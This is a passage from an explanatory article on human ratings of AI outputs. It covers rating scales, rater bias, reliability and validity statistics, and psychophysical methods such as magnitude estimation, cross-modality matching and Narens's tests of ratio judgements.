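# Graded human ratings of AI outputs: rating scales, rater bias and the validity of ratio judgements

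## What does a number from a human rater measure?

A graded human rating is a number that a person gives to say how good, natural, accurate or harmful something is. Companies and researchers collect such ratings of the text, speech and images that AI systems produce, because most of these outputs have no answer key to check them against. They average the ratings and use the averages to rank systems, train new ones and judge whether an output is safe. Psychologists were already asking listeners to judge loudness in numbers in the 1930s, and most of the theory about what such numbers mean comes from psychology and educational testing.

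In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (Kara and Işık, 2026), three neurosurgeons rated chatbot answers to questions that patients ask after spinal surgery. Each surgeon scored every answer for patient safety, from 1 (unsafe advice or missing warning signs) to 4 (appropriate warnings and clear advice on when to see a doctor). An answer from Google's Gemini about wound discharge received scores of 2, 3 and 4, which average 3.00.

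A rating involves three distinct quantities. The first is the quality of the answer, in this case how safe it is for a patient to follow. The second is each surgeon's private impression of that quality, which depends on what the surgeon knows and notices. The third is the number the surgeon reports. The rule that turns the impression into the number is the rater's response function. A rater with impression p reports x = f(p), and f can differ from rater to rater. On a four-point scale, f is a step function with three cut points, and the number depends on how many of them p exceeds.

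The surgeons who gave scores of 2, 3 and 4 could have used the scale alike but seen different things in the answer, or they could equally have had the same impression but different cut points. We cannot tell which from those three scores alone, though the rest of the data help a little. Only two of the study's 90 answers got a 2 or lower for accuracy or safety from anyone, so the surgeon who gave the 2 rarely gave low scores and probably saw a gap that the other two missed or forgave.

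Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, make a similar point about language models used as judges. Each score is a noisy sign of a hidden quality, and is also affected by the judge's habits and the difficulty of the item, but public rankings treat it as a direct measurement of quality. Collecting more scores from the same judges narrows the error bars around an estimate that may still be wrong. When the raters are human, there may also be no single quality that they are all trying to judge, for example when they rate a chatbot's reply about abortion.

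### Rating formats and their uses

In a category rating, often called a Likert rating, the rater picks one of a fixed set of ordered options, as the surgeons did. The mean opinion score (MOS) that speech researchers use is not a separate rating method, but the average of listeners' category ratings from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

On a slider, or visual analogue scale, the rater places a marker on a continuous line with labelled ends. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues used one in late 2023, when nearly 1,400 people around the world rated replies from 21 language models between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored each position as a number from 1 to 100 and hid it from the participants so that earlier numbers would not anchor later ones. The researchers preferred ratings to simple choices partly because anyone can turn ratings into a ranking, but a ranking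 does not show whether the replies were all poor or all excellent. They conceded that a slider is more demanding to use and that its scores are harder to compare between people.

Magnitude estimation has no fixed range. Raters give numbers in proportion to how strong or good each item seems, so a voice that seems twice as natural gets twice the number. Sometimes they start from a reference item with a stated value. In best-worst choice, the rater sees a small set of outputs, often four, and picks the best and the worst. A researcher can then score each output by how often raters picked it as best, minus how often they picked it as worst. Pairwise comparison is simpler because the rater only chooses the better of two outputs, but, as Katoch and colleagues mention, the rater can't report that both are bad.

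Machine translation researchers, for example, use these numbers to compare systems in an annual contest run by the WMT conference. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published a provisional ranking from automatic metrics and said that the official ranking, from human evaluation, would replace it. They worried that automatic metrics may favour systems that use similar metrics to choose among their draft translations.

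Developers also train models on ratings. A reward model learns to predict people's judgements and then supplies the training signal for another model. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a Google Translate program that evaluates translations by predicting their quality. It is not a reward model, but it is also trained on ratings, including scores from 0 to 100, mostly from non-expert raters, for nearly 50 language pairs. A model that learns to predict raters' scores learns their response functions along with the quality of what they rated.

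In the neurosurgeons' study, a current example of grading safety, the average safety scores were 3.82 for Claude, 3.77 for ChatGPT and 3.69 for Gemini. Kara and Işık also flagged an answer for review if any surgeon rated it 2 or lower for accuracy or safety. Averaging the ratings assumes that the steps between points on the scale are equal, but flagging depends only on whether a rating is 2 or lower.

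### Scale types and permissible arithmetic

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members were still divided when they delivered their final report in 1940. The psychologist S. S. Stevens thought they were arguing over the meaning of the word "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he proposed classifying scales by how far their numbers can be changed without losing the information they represent.

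| Scale | Permissible transformation | What keeps its meaning | Statistics that become available | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any increasing function, x′ = f(x) | order | median, percentiles | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | order and relative differences | mean, standard deviation | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | order, relative differences and ratios | coefficient of variation | length |

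Each scale also permits the statistics listed in the rows above it. Stevens put the nominal scale below all three. Its numbers are only names, like those on football shirts. Temperature shows how the test works. Readings of 10, 20 and 30 degrees Celsius become 50, 68 and 86 in Fahrenheit. The two steps between readings are equal in both systems, so it makes sense to compare differences. But 20 is twice 10 while 68 is only 1.36 times 50, so it makes no sense to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as warm as 10.

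Relabelling a category on an ordinal scale can change which system has the higher mean. Suppose two raters use a four-point scale and give system A 3 and 3, and system B 1 and 4. A has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. If the top category is relabelled from 4 to 7, the order of the categories and each rater's ordering of the systems stay the same, so this is a permissible transformation. A's mean is still 3, but B's is now (1 + 7)/2 = 4. The medians reverse too, because the median of two numbers is usually defined as their average.

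One rater prefers A and the other prefers B, so order alone gives a draw. A led only because of an assumption about the spacing between categories. If t is the label of the top category, B overtakes A once t exceeds 5, which means the step from the third category to the fourth is larger than the distance from the first to the third. Whether that is plausible depends on what the categories mean. It is hard to believe on the surgeons' safety scale, where going from 3 to 4 repairs minor omissions while going from 1 to 3 replaces unsafe advice with mostly sound advice. It might well be true on a scale of how funny a joke is.

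Many comparisons are more robust than this one. If, for every category, system A has at least as large a share of its ratings in that category or above as system B has, no increasing relabelling can put B ahead. A reversal is possible only when the distributions cross, as they do here, where B has more 4s and also more 1s. Relabelling doesn't affect the surgeons' flag either, because counting answers with a score of 2 or lower uses only the order of the categories. A researcher who wants more than order from category ratings can use an ordinal model, such as the one in *Rating the Raters* (2026), which estimates the boundaries between categories from the data instead of assuming equal steps.

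A finer scale does not solve the problem by itself. A slider may have 100 positions, but a rater may not mean the same improvement by moving it from 20 to 30 as by moving it from 80 to 90. Stevens believed that people could produce ratio scales, and his example was the sone scale of loudness, which is based on listeners' judgements of how loud one tone is in proportion to another. If people can judge AI outputs in this way too, statements such as "twice as natural" have a clear meaning.

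Statisticians have argued ever since about whether the type of scale should restrict the choice of statistics. Stevens wrote that, strictly, psychologists should not compute means on their ordinal scales, but he gave this a "pragmatic sanction" because it often produced fruitful results. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce took the stricter view that a conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice if it changes when the labels are replaced with an equally good set.

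Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) side with the critics and collect their objections in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. Frederic Lord imagined someone accusing a professor of selling first-year students football shirts with unusually low numbers. Shirt numbers are only labels, but a statistician can average them to test the accusation because it is about the numbers themselves. John Tukey thought that all knowledge rests on some approximation, so it was a misuse of statistics to treat data as only a ranking because their scale was not perfectly interval.

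Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traces part of the quarrel to two ideas of what measurement is for. On the representational view, the numbers should reflect relations among the objects. On the operational view, the procedure defines the quantity, and the numbers are judged by how well they predict. Ratings of AI outputs serve both purposes. A company that uses average slider scores to predict which assistant its customers will keep can check the prediction without worrying about scale type. Someone who concludes from a gap in means that system A is better than system B is making a claim about quality, and should ask whether another reasonable way of assigning numbers to the ratings would reverse it. Researchers often mix the two approaches. Kara and Işık averaged the surgeons' scores for each answer, which assumes equal steps on the scale, and then compared the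 chatbots with a Friedman test, which uses only ranks.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which the numbers would be the same with other raters or on another occasion. Validity is whether they reflect the quality that people take them to reflect. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, adopts a strict definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a measure is valid for a property if the property exists and differences in it cause the differences in the scores.

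For numerical ratings the usual index of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the items. In its simplest form, call the variance between items V and the variance of single ratings around each item's long-run average E. Then

ICC for one rater = V / (V + E)

ICC for the average of k raters = V / (V + E/k)

Averaging over k raters reduces the error without changing the differences between items. If r is the one-rater ICC, the second line becomes kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which researchers can use to work out in advance how many raters a study needs.

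Averaging several people's ratings can make them much more reliable. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) calculated the ICC for WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that 13 people each rated for similarity from 1 to 10. It was 0.590 for one rater and 0.950 for the average of all 13. They recommend reporting both figures, because the first describes the rating process and the second describes the averages people use.

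In the neurosurgeons' study, the ICC for patient safety was 0.246 for one surgeon and 0.494 for the average of three. By the Spearman-Brown formula, it would take 13 surgeons to pass 0.8. ICCs this low can occur even when surgeons give similar ratings. For accuracy, the ICCs were almost the same (0.250 and 0.500), although 207 of the 270 individual ratings were 4s. When nearly all the answers are good, V is small, and even mild disagreement accounts for most of the variation.

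An ICC also depends on how it treats rater strictness, a rater's general tendency to give low or high scores. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* distinguishes three versions by their assumptions. ICC(1,1) assumes that raters have no systematic bias. ICC(2,1) allows for bias and treats the raters as a random sample from a larger group, while ICC(3,1) treats them as the only raters of interest. Suppose one rater gives four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a stricter rater gives the same answers 4, 3, 2 and 1. ICC(2,1) is 0.77 in the form that requires raters to match in absolute level, and ICC(3,1) is 1 in the form that requires only consistency. The two raters may have had identical impressions of the answers but turned them into scores differently.

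*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, but the user must choose a scale type, which determines how to count a difference between two scores. The nominal version counts every mismatch equally, while the interval version squares the numerical difference. In Krippendorff's example with four observers and 12 items, the same ratings give an alpha of 0.743 for the nominal version, 0.815 for the ordinal, 0.849 for the interval and 0.797 for the ratio.

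Raters can agree closely with each other and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose two people rate four chatbot answers for factual accuracy from 1 to 5, and a fact-checker later tests ten statements in each answer. The numbers are again invented.

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Correct statements out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| S | 1 | 2 | 9 |

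The raters differ by one point on one answer, so the average squared difference within an answer is 1/4 = 0.25. The eight scores form 28 pairs, with an average squared difference of 135/28 = 4.82. The interval version of alpha is 1 − 0.25/4.82, or about 0.95. The ICC is 0.96 for one rater and 0.98 for the average of the two. By any usual standard these ratings are highly reliable, but they put the answers in exactly the wrong order. Both raters were responding to confident, polished prose, and in this set the polished answers contained the most mistakes. Adding more raters with the same taste would move the ICC closer to 1 without correcting the order.

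Stanford AIMS Lab describes a parallel case from automatic testing, in which a hypothetical coding benchmark's rankings barely change between runs, but its problems come from a tutorial website that was in the top-scoring models' training data. The scores are stable because the models repeat memorised solutions, so the scores are poor evidence of coding ability.

Validity problems in real studies are usually less stark. To rate quality, Kara and Işık adapted DISCERN, an older instrument for judging written information about treatment choices, and they state that nobody has validated the adapted version. They also used a standard prompt to instruct every chatbot to mention warning signs and say when to seek medical help, so their safety scores measure only how well a chatbot writes safety advice on request. Even with many surgeons rating, a chatbot could score well and still leave the warnings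 out when a patient asks a question without those instructions.

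## How do magnitude estimation and cross-modality matching work?

Stevens promoted two procedures for getting ratio judgements from people. In magnitude estimation, people give numbers in proportion to what they perceive. In cross-modality matching, they adjust one thing until it seems as strong as another, without giving numbers. For example, they might squeeze a handle as hard as a light seems bright.

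### A magnitude estimation session

A session begins with instructions, such as those from a 1962 loudness experiment that Stevens and Greenbaum (1966) reprint in *Regression effect in psychophysical judgment*. Listeners could give the first noise any number that seemed appropriate. They were then told to give a noise that sounded three times as loud a number three times as large, and a noise that sounded a fifth as loud a number a fifth as large. The numbers have no upper limit and fractions are allowed, but zero is not, because the analysis uses logarithms and zero has no logarithm.

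The experimenter can also start with a reference item and fix its value, for example by calling the first noise 10. Stevens and Greenbaum preferred to let people choose their own starting number. Raters like round numbers, so if everyone starts from 10, their answers cluster around the same values. When raters start from different numbers, these distortions partly average out.

Raters then practise on something easy to judge. Keller (2003), in *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*, trained 34 German speakers on line lengths before asking them how acceptable various sentences were. The participants gave a reference line any number they liked and numbered other lines in proportion to it. Lines suit this because anyone can see when one is twice as long as another. The participants then rated practice sentences, followed by the experiment's 48 sentences in a different random order for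 each person. Half of the 48 were fillers that covered the whole range from good to bad. Keller showed examples of acceptable and unacceptable sentences but never defined acceptability.

Sessions can be short. Stevens and Greenbaum found that people settle into a consistent pattern after the first series of judgements, so further repetitions add little. They usually found two judgements of each stimulus per person to be enough.

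The analysis has to account for each person using a different unit. In this invented example, three people judge how clearly three chatbot answers explain a tax rule, and each freely picks a starting number.

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 | 1 | 20.3 |
| B | 20 | 200 | 4 | 74.7 |
| C | 40 | 100 | 16 | 52.0 |

B has the highest arithmetic mean, although two of the three raters thought C was the clearest. Rater 2 preferred B and used the largest numbers, so Rater 2's ratings affect the mean more than the others' do.

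Logarithms solve this by turning ratios into differences. In base 10, doubling a number adds 0.30 to its logarithm, whether the number goes from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. A rater's choice of unit adds the same constant to all of that rater's logarithms, so subtracting their average from each one removes the constant. The averages here are 1.30, 2.00 and 0.60.

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean | Converted back |
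|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.26 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 |

Averaging logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. C now ranks highest, with 1.6 times the clarity of B and about five times that of A.

Because every rater judged every answer, the geometric means of the raw numbers (7.9, 25.2 and 40) have the same proportions. Removing the units only removed the spread caused by different starting points. Removing them matters more when raters judge different answers, which is common in large evaluations. If Rater 2 had skipped C, the raw geometric means of B and C would both be about 25, even though one of the two people who judged C found it twice as clear as B and the other found it four times as clear.

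Subtracting each rater's average can also distort scores. A rater who happened to receive only poor answers would end up with the same average as everyone else, making those answers look better than they were. Keller instead divided each judgement by the number the same person had given a reference sentence. This works even when raters see different items, but one odd judgement of the reference shifts all of that rater's scores.

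### Stevens's power law

For a light or a noise, the experimenter can compare people's numbers with the reading on an instrument. In 1957, after dozens of such experiments, Stevens proposed that the two follow a power law:

reported magnitude = k × (stimulus)^a

The constant k depends on the units, and the exponent a depends on what people are judging. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(reported magnitude) = log k + a × log(stimulus)

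This is the equation of a straight line, so the judgements fall on a line with slope a when both axes are logarithmic, as RIT's *Stevens' Power Law* explains. Doubling the stimulus multiplies the reported magnitude by 2^a, however strong the stimulus was. The exponents below come from Appalachian State University's *Representative Exponents Stevens' Power Law*.

| What people judged | Exponent | Effect of doubling the stimulus |
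|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a patch of light in the dark | 0.33 | × 1.26 |
| Loudness of a 3,000 Hz tone | 0.67 | × 1.59 |
| Area of a projected square | 0.7 | × 1.62 |
| Length of a projected line | 1.0 | × 2.00 |
| Sweetness of sugar solution | 1.3 | × 2.46 |
| Heaviness of lifted weights | 1.45 | × 2.73 |
| Force of a squeeze | 1.7 | × 3.25 |
| Electric shock | 3.5 | × 11.3 |

By these figures, a light must be about eight times as intense to look twice as bright, while an electric shock feels twice as strong when the current increases by only 22 percent.

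An exponent also depends on how the experimenter measures the stimulus. Keller's loudness exponent of 0.3 is for sound energy, and Stevens and Greenbaum's 0.6 is for sound pressure. The two values agree because sound energy is proportional to the square of sound pressure.

Keller also mentions two long-standing objections to the law. A power function can fit almost any steadily rising curve within measurement error, and the close fit may come from averaging over people. *What are we estimating* (2016) also observes that power laws seem to fit group data better than individual data. It questions what the exponent measures, since a person's numbers reflect both perception and a way of using numbers. Suppose perceived loudness grows as (stimulus)^p, and the listener reports (loudness)^c. The measured exponent is then a = p × c, and the experiment can't separate the two factors. A value of 0.6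 could come from p = 0.6 and c = 1, an exact report, or from p = 1.2 and c = 0.5, a listener who reports the square root of every ratio.

### Matching one sense to another

Cross-modality matching offers a partial check. Suppose the perceived strength of one stimulus, S, is k₁S^a and that of another, T, is k₂T^b. A person who adjusts T until the two seem equally strong sets

k₁S^a = k₂T^b

and solving for T gives

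T = (k₁/k₂)^(1/b) × S^(a/b)

The matches should therefore also follow a power law, with exponent a/b. We can thus predict the result of an experiment in which people give no numbers from two exponents measured in experiments in which they do.

In *Growth of sensation on seven continua as measured by force of handgrip*, Stevens, Mack and Stevens (1960) had people squeeze a hand dynamometer, which measures grip force, to match the strength of electric currents, lights, noises, tones and vibrations. On earlier number scales, brightness has an exponent of 0.33 and squeezing 1.7, so grip force should grow as light intensity raised to the power 0.33/1.7 = 0.19. Doubling the light should make people squeeze only 14 percent harder. For electric shock, the predicted exponent is 3.5/1.7 = 2.06, so doubling the current should make them squeeze about four times as hard. The researchers reported that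 the number scales predicted the form of all five grip functions.

### The regression effect

When people match one variable to another, they shorten the range of the one they adjust, setting it too high for weak stimuli and too low for strong ones. Stevens and Greenbaum called this the regression effect. How well a match fits the prediction therefore depends on which variable people adjust.

One of their experiments shows how large the effect can be. Ten people heard a burst of white noise and then switched off a red light when it seemed to have lasted as long as the noise. The noises ran from 0.3 to 5 seconds, a ratio of about 17, but the average light settings ran only from 0.34 to 4.09 seconds, a ratio of 12. When the same people ended a noise to match lights of 0.3 to 5 seconds, their settings ran from 0.33 to 3.00 seconds, a ratio of 9.

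These data let us compare prediction with observation, because the researchers also had people judge the same kinds of duration in numbers. They used magnitude estimation and its reverse, magnitude production, in which the experimenter reads out a number and the person makes a light or noise last for a proportional time. The regression effect lowers the exponent in estimation, where people control the numbers, and raises it in production, where they control the stimulus.

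| | Exponent for noise | Exponent for light |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude estimation | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Magnitude production | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| Geometric mean of the two | 1.02 | 1.04 |

Stevens and Greenbaum favoured the geometric mean of the slopes from the two directions of matching because it gives the same line whichever quantity goes on the horizontal axis. The predicted exponent for light duration as a function of noise duration is 1.02/1.04 = 0.98. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the matched durations has a slope of 0.87 when people controlled the light and 1.30 when they controlled the noise. The geometric mean of these slopes is 1.06, which is 8 percent above the prediction. A researcher who had run only one direction would have found an exponent about 12 percent below the prediction or more than 30 percent above it.

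An 8 percent error is small, but this was an easy test. People judge durations roughly in proportion to their actual length, so both exponents are close to 1 and their ratio was almost bound to be close to 1 too. The grip experiments were a harder test because the predicted exponent for shock is more than ten times the one for brightness.

Stevens and Greenbaum suspected that this regression has several causes. When two quantities correlate imperfectly, the line that predicts the first from the second differs from the line that predicts the second from the first, so some regression is unavoidable. Regression also increases when the judgement is harder. When people matched lights to sounds, the two lines were closer together if people could press keys to see and hear the stimuli whenever they liked than if they had to wait about eight seconds between them. Equipment can also limit the range,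 and people may avoid making a sound unpleasantly loud.

*Cross-modal matching and internal references* proposes that people compare each stimulus with an internal reference, which depends on whether the stimulus is fixed or adjustable. If so, the effect should disappear when people only say which of two stimuli is more intense and don't know which one the experimenter is varying.

The effect varies a lot between people. One cautious listener in the 1962 loudness experiment had an exponent of 0.4 in magnitude estimation and 0.9 in magnitude production. The geometric mean is 0.6, the standard value for loudness, though Stevens and Greenbaum warned that this might not be the listener's true exponent. If the true exponent is 0.6, then in magnitude estimation the listener gave a noise that seemed four times as loud as another a number only about 2.5 times as large.

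They concluded that magnitude estimation alone tends to give exponents that are too low. Ratings of AI-written text are open to the same error, which is harder to correct because magnitude production is not available in its usual form. That method has people adjust the stimulus themselves, for example by turning a knob to make a noise louder, and they cannot adjust the clarity of a chatbot's answer this way. If raters say that one answer is three times as clear as another, the ratio of their impressions may well be larger than three.

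### What a match cannot show

A successful match does not show that people's numbers are proportional to their impressions. Suppose everyone reports the square root of every ratio they perceive. The true exponents for brightness and grip would then be 0.66 and 3.4 instead of 0.33 and 1.7, but their ratio would still be 0.19. In general, if the true exponents are p and q and people report (impression)^c, the measured exponents are pc and qc, and c cancels in the ratio.

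The same argument covers any increasing response function f, even one that isn't a power. People who match a light to a squeeze make two impressions equal, so f would assign both the same number. A match therefore tests whether people turn impressions into numbers by the same rule for both senses. The test would fail if they compressed their numbers for lights but not for squeezes. It can't reveal a distortion that affects both senses equally, so testing whether the numbers truly represent ratios takes other kinds of experiment.

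### From loudness to sentences

Social scientists soon used magnitude estimation for things that no instrument can measure, such as the seriousness of crimes. In 1996 Ellen Bard, Dan Robertson and Antonella Sorace brought it to linguistics, where researchers usually asked people to rate the acceptability of sentences on five- or seven-point scales. Bard and her colleagues wanted to make finer distinctions and to treat differences in acceptability as quantities.

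In their procedure, which the University of Edinburgh's *WebExp Demo Paradigm* reproduces as a web experiment, people first match numbers to line lengths, then judge sentences in the same way, in proportion to a reference sentence. The line task lets people practise judging in proportion and lets the researcher check whether they do. If someone gives 50 to a 10-centimetre line and 60 to a 20-centimetre line, they are probably not working in ratios, and there is little reason to treat their sentence judgements as ratios.

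As Bard and colleagues themselves pointed out, acceptability has no physical form that anyone could measure, so there is nothing to put on the horizontal axis. Keller's answer was to count how many rules of word order a sentence broke. His sentences broke between none and five of the rules for German subordinate clauses, which put the verb last, the subject before the objects, and pronouns before full nouns. With acceptability in units of the reference sentence, the best-fitting curve was

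acceptability = 2.21 − 1.21 × (number of violations)^0.36

On this curve, the first violation lowers the rating by 1.21, more than the next four combined, and the second lowers it by only 0.34. Keller noted that the curve's exponent lies within the range found for sensory judgements. The fit improved when he let the rules have different weights, and a misplaced verb lowered the rating the most.

The evidence for a power law here is weaker than for loudness. The equation needs an additional constant for the acceptability of a faultless sentence, and the count of broken rules depends on a theory of German grammar. A straight line fitted almost as well as the curve, with a correlation of 0.67 against 0.78 after adjustment for the number of constants. Keller called the difference significant, but his test statistic was 1.68 with 24 degrees of freedom, below the 1.71 required for significance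 in a one-tailed test at the 5 percent level. The experiment shows that untrained people can apply the method to an abstract quality and give graded, orderly answers, but it is not enough to support a finding that one sentence is "twice as acceptable" as another.

### A matching study for AI outputs

Researchers have used magnitude estimation on machine-written text, as in the 2018 RankME method, but no published study appears to have applied cross-modality matching to AI outputs. Such a study would not be difficult to run and could show whether raters use numbers for AI outputs as they do for simple sensations.

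Suppose 30 people judge the clarity of 20 chatbot answers. The answers should range from excellent to badly confusing, because a narrow set would leave the slope uncertain. In one session the raters give each answer a number, and in another they squeeze a grip sensor with a force that matches each answer's clarity. They also do both tasks for tones that vary in loudness.

The tones show how each person's numbers relate to their squeezes. With the published exponents, numbers grow as sound pressure to the power 0.6, and grip grows as sound pressure to the power 0.6/1.7, or about 0.35. Numbers should therefore grow as grip to the power 1.7. This relation doesn't involve sound pressure, so it can be tested on the answers even though clarity has no physical measure. If a person squeezes twice as hard for one answer as for another, the number they give it should be about 3.25 times as large.

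The researcher should compare the slope for the answers with the slope the same raters produced for the tones, rather than with the textbook value of 1.7. The raters control both the number and the squeeze in all four tasks, so the regression effect shortens both ranges, and using the same two responses for tones and answers should cancel much of it. Both responses also contain random error, so an ordinary regression of one on the other would give too shallow a slope. Dividing the standard deviation of the log numbers by that of the log squeezes gives the geometric mean of the two regression slopes, the compromise that Stevens and Greenbaum used.

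If the slope were 1.7 for the tones but 1.0 for the answers, the raters would be spreading their numbers less for answers than for tones, perhaps out of a habit, learned at school, of marking writing out of 100. Their magnitude estimates would then understate ratios of clarity relative to ratios of loudness. If the slopes were equal, the raters would be using numbers in the same way for both, but they might still be judging polish instead of clarity.

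Memory could also produce a false agreement between the numbers and the squeezes. A rater who remembers calling an answer 80 may squeeze to match the number 80 instead of the answer, so it would be safer to have one group give numbers and another squeeze, with both groups judging the tones. Most people who rate AI outputs work online and have no grip sensor. They could draw lines instead, which have an exponent of 1.0, but the edge of the screen would limit the length of the lines and make the task close to a slider rating.

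## Are magnitude estimates really ratios?

When a rater gives one answer 20 and another 10, the instructions for magnitude estimation imply that the first seemed twice as good. That reading assumes that the rater's impressions have ratios, as lengths do, and that "twice" stands for a ratio of 2. Narens (2006), in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture*, calls this the strong form of direct measurement. In the weak form, "twice" still stands for a single ratio, but that ratio could be 1.7 or 3.

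Cross-modality matching can't test the strong form, because a distortion that affects both senses equally cancels out. Researchers can instead use a single sense and check whether a person's ratios are consistent with each other.

### Two conditions for ratio judgements

Louis Narens proposed two such checks in *A theory of ratio magnitude estimation* (1996). They are easiest to follow for magnitude production. Let Tₚ(t) be the tone a listener sets when asked for one p times as loud as tone t.

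The first condition is commutativity. Doubling the loudness and then tripling it must lead to the same tone as tripling and then doubling:

T₃(T₂(t)) = T₂(T₃(t))

The second is multiplicativity. Both routes must also lead to the tone that the listener would set for "six times as loud":

T₃(T₂(t)) = T₆(t)

The same must hold for any other pair of numbers p and q, with their product in place of 6.

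To see what each condition tests, suppose that a listener asked for "p times as loud" multiplies the loudness by g(p), which may not equal p. Doubling and then tripling multiplies the loudness by g(2) × g(3), and the reverse order by g(3) × g(2). These products are equal for any g, as long as "twice" stands for the same ratio at every loudness. Multiplicativity also requires that g(2) × g(3) = g(6), which is true if the numbers can be taken at face value, so that g(p) = p.

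Narens proved the converse, given some technical assumptions about order and continuity. If a person's adjustments commute, there is a ratio scale on which each instruction multiplies the loudness by a fixed factor. If the adjustments are also multiplicative, those factors can be the numbers in the instructions. If they commute but are not multiplicative, the person's impressions still fit a ratio scale, but the numbers are not positions on it, so a researcher would first have to find g.

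A listener could pass both tests and still distort every ratio. Suppose someone always produces the square root of the requested ratio, so that a request for "four times as loud" yields a sound twice as loud. Then g(2) × g(3) = √2 × √3 = √6 = g(6), and the listener passes both tests. The same is true if g is any other power of p. A failure of multiplicativity is therefore more informative than a success, because it rules out both accurate ratios and any distortion that a researcher could correct with a single exponent.

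### Loudness and brightness

Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) tested both conditions on themselves and eight students. A tone of 40 or 55 decibels alternated with a second tone, and the listener pressed buttons to change the second until it seemed two, three, five, six or seven times as loud. On other trials, the listener had to make the second tone three times as loud as one they had earlier set as a doubling, or twice as loud as one they had set as a tripling. The experimenters mixed all the trials at random, and each listener made 15 adjustments of every kind.

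One typical listener, starting from 40 decibels, produced these averages:

| Instruction | Average setting (decibels) |
|---|---|
| Twice as loud, then three times as loud | 86.5 |
| Three times as loud, then twice as loud | 86.9 |
| Six times as loud | 81.9 |

The first two settings are statistically indistinguishable, but the third is about 5 decibels lower. The other listeners' results were similar. When each combination of listener and starting level was tested separately, commutativity held in 17 of 19 cases, and multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17.

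The failures were large. On average, the two-step tone was about 5 decibels above the "six times" tone, roughly five times the smallest difference people can hear. It was even 3.5 to 4 decibels above the tone the same listeners set for "seven times as loud". So the listeners' numbers were not always in the right order, let alone in the right proportions.

Two adjustments might accumulate more error than one, which could explain the gap. To check this, Ellermeier and Faulhammer had two of the listeners match a tone and then produce one six times as loud as their match, so that both routes had two steps. The gap remained, but the check is imperfect because matching a tone is easier than doubling it. Comparing "twice, then six times" with "three times, then four times" would have been fairer, but it would have required tones that were uncomfortably loud for most listeners.

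The rule g(p) = 1.5p comes close to fitting the results. It gives g(2) = 3 and g(3) = 4.5, and their product, 13.5, equals g(9). As this predicts, the two-step tones were roughly as loud as the listeners' other settings suggest a "nine times as loud" tone would be. But the rule also gives g(1) = 1.5, so a listener asked to match a tone would set the second tone one and a half times as loud as the first. The true rule must be more complicated, and may differ between people.

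Ellermeier and Faulhammer also describe a parallel study by Peißner that used the brightness of circles on a computer screen. Commutativity held for 8 of 11 people, and multiplicativity failed for 9 of the 10 tested for it.

Zimmer (2005) used fractions instead of multiples, asking listeners to make a tone a half, a third or a sixth as loud as a reference tone. Narens reports that the adjustments again commuted, but that taking a half of a third again did not give the same loudness as taking a sixth. In a second experiment with seven listeners, Zimmer looked for a specific increasing function that would convert the stated fractions into true ones, but could not establish one for most of the listeners. It is therefore doubtful that researchers could keep the same instructions and correct the numbers afterwards.

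In all these studies people adjusted a stimulus to fit a number, whereas raters of AI outputs choose a number to fit an output. If people use numbers the same way in both tasks, a listener who calls tone B twice as loud as tone A, and tone C three times as loud as B, would call C about nine times as loud as A. Narens believes that his theory also covers magnitude estimation. Ellermeier and Faulhammer doubt that it applies when people give numbers freely, without a reference item, because each judgement then involves one stimulus instead of a pair.

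### Sentences

Loudness ought to be an easy case, since sound has a physical intensity and silence is an obvious zero. The linguist Jon Sprouse tried the same kind of test on the acceptability of sentences. *Judgment Data* (Schütze and Sprouse, 2011) summarises his finding that people could not make ratio comparisons between sentences. Listeners did better with loudness, because they combined their ratios consistently and only the number words were wrong.

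Schütze and Sprouse also report that people reuse a small set of numbers, often multiples of five or ten, so participants may be treating the task as a category rating with no top category.

Earlier work by Sprouse also suggests that raters don't use the reference sentence as a unit. Changing the reference shifted the ratings of some types of sentence more than others, whereas a change of unit would multiply all the ratings by the same factor, as switching from metres to feet does. Repeating the reference throughout the session may also make similar sentences easier to process, which would raise their scores for a reason unrelated to ratios.

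Even if magnitude estimates are not ratios, supporters of the method could still claim that it captures finer distinctions than a fixed scale. Weskott and Fanselow tested this claim in *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability* (2011), using German sentences that put the subject before the object, which is the usual order, and sentences that reversed it. One group of 48 people judged the sentences as acceptable or unacceptable in one session and on a seven-point scale in another, two weeks apart. A second group of 48 made the same yes-or-no judgements and also gave magnitude estimates.

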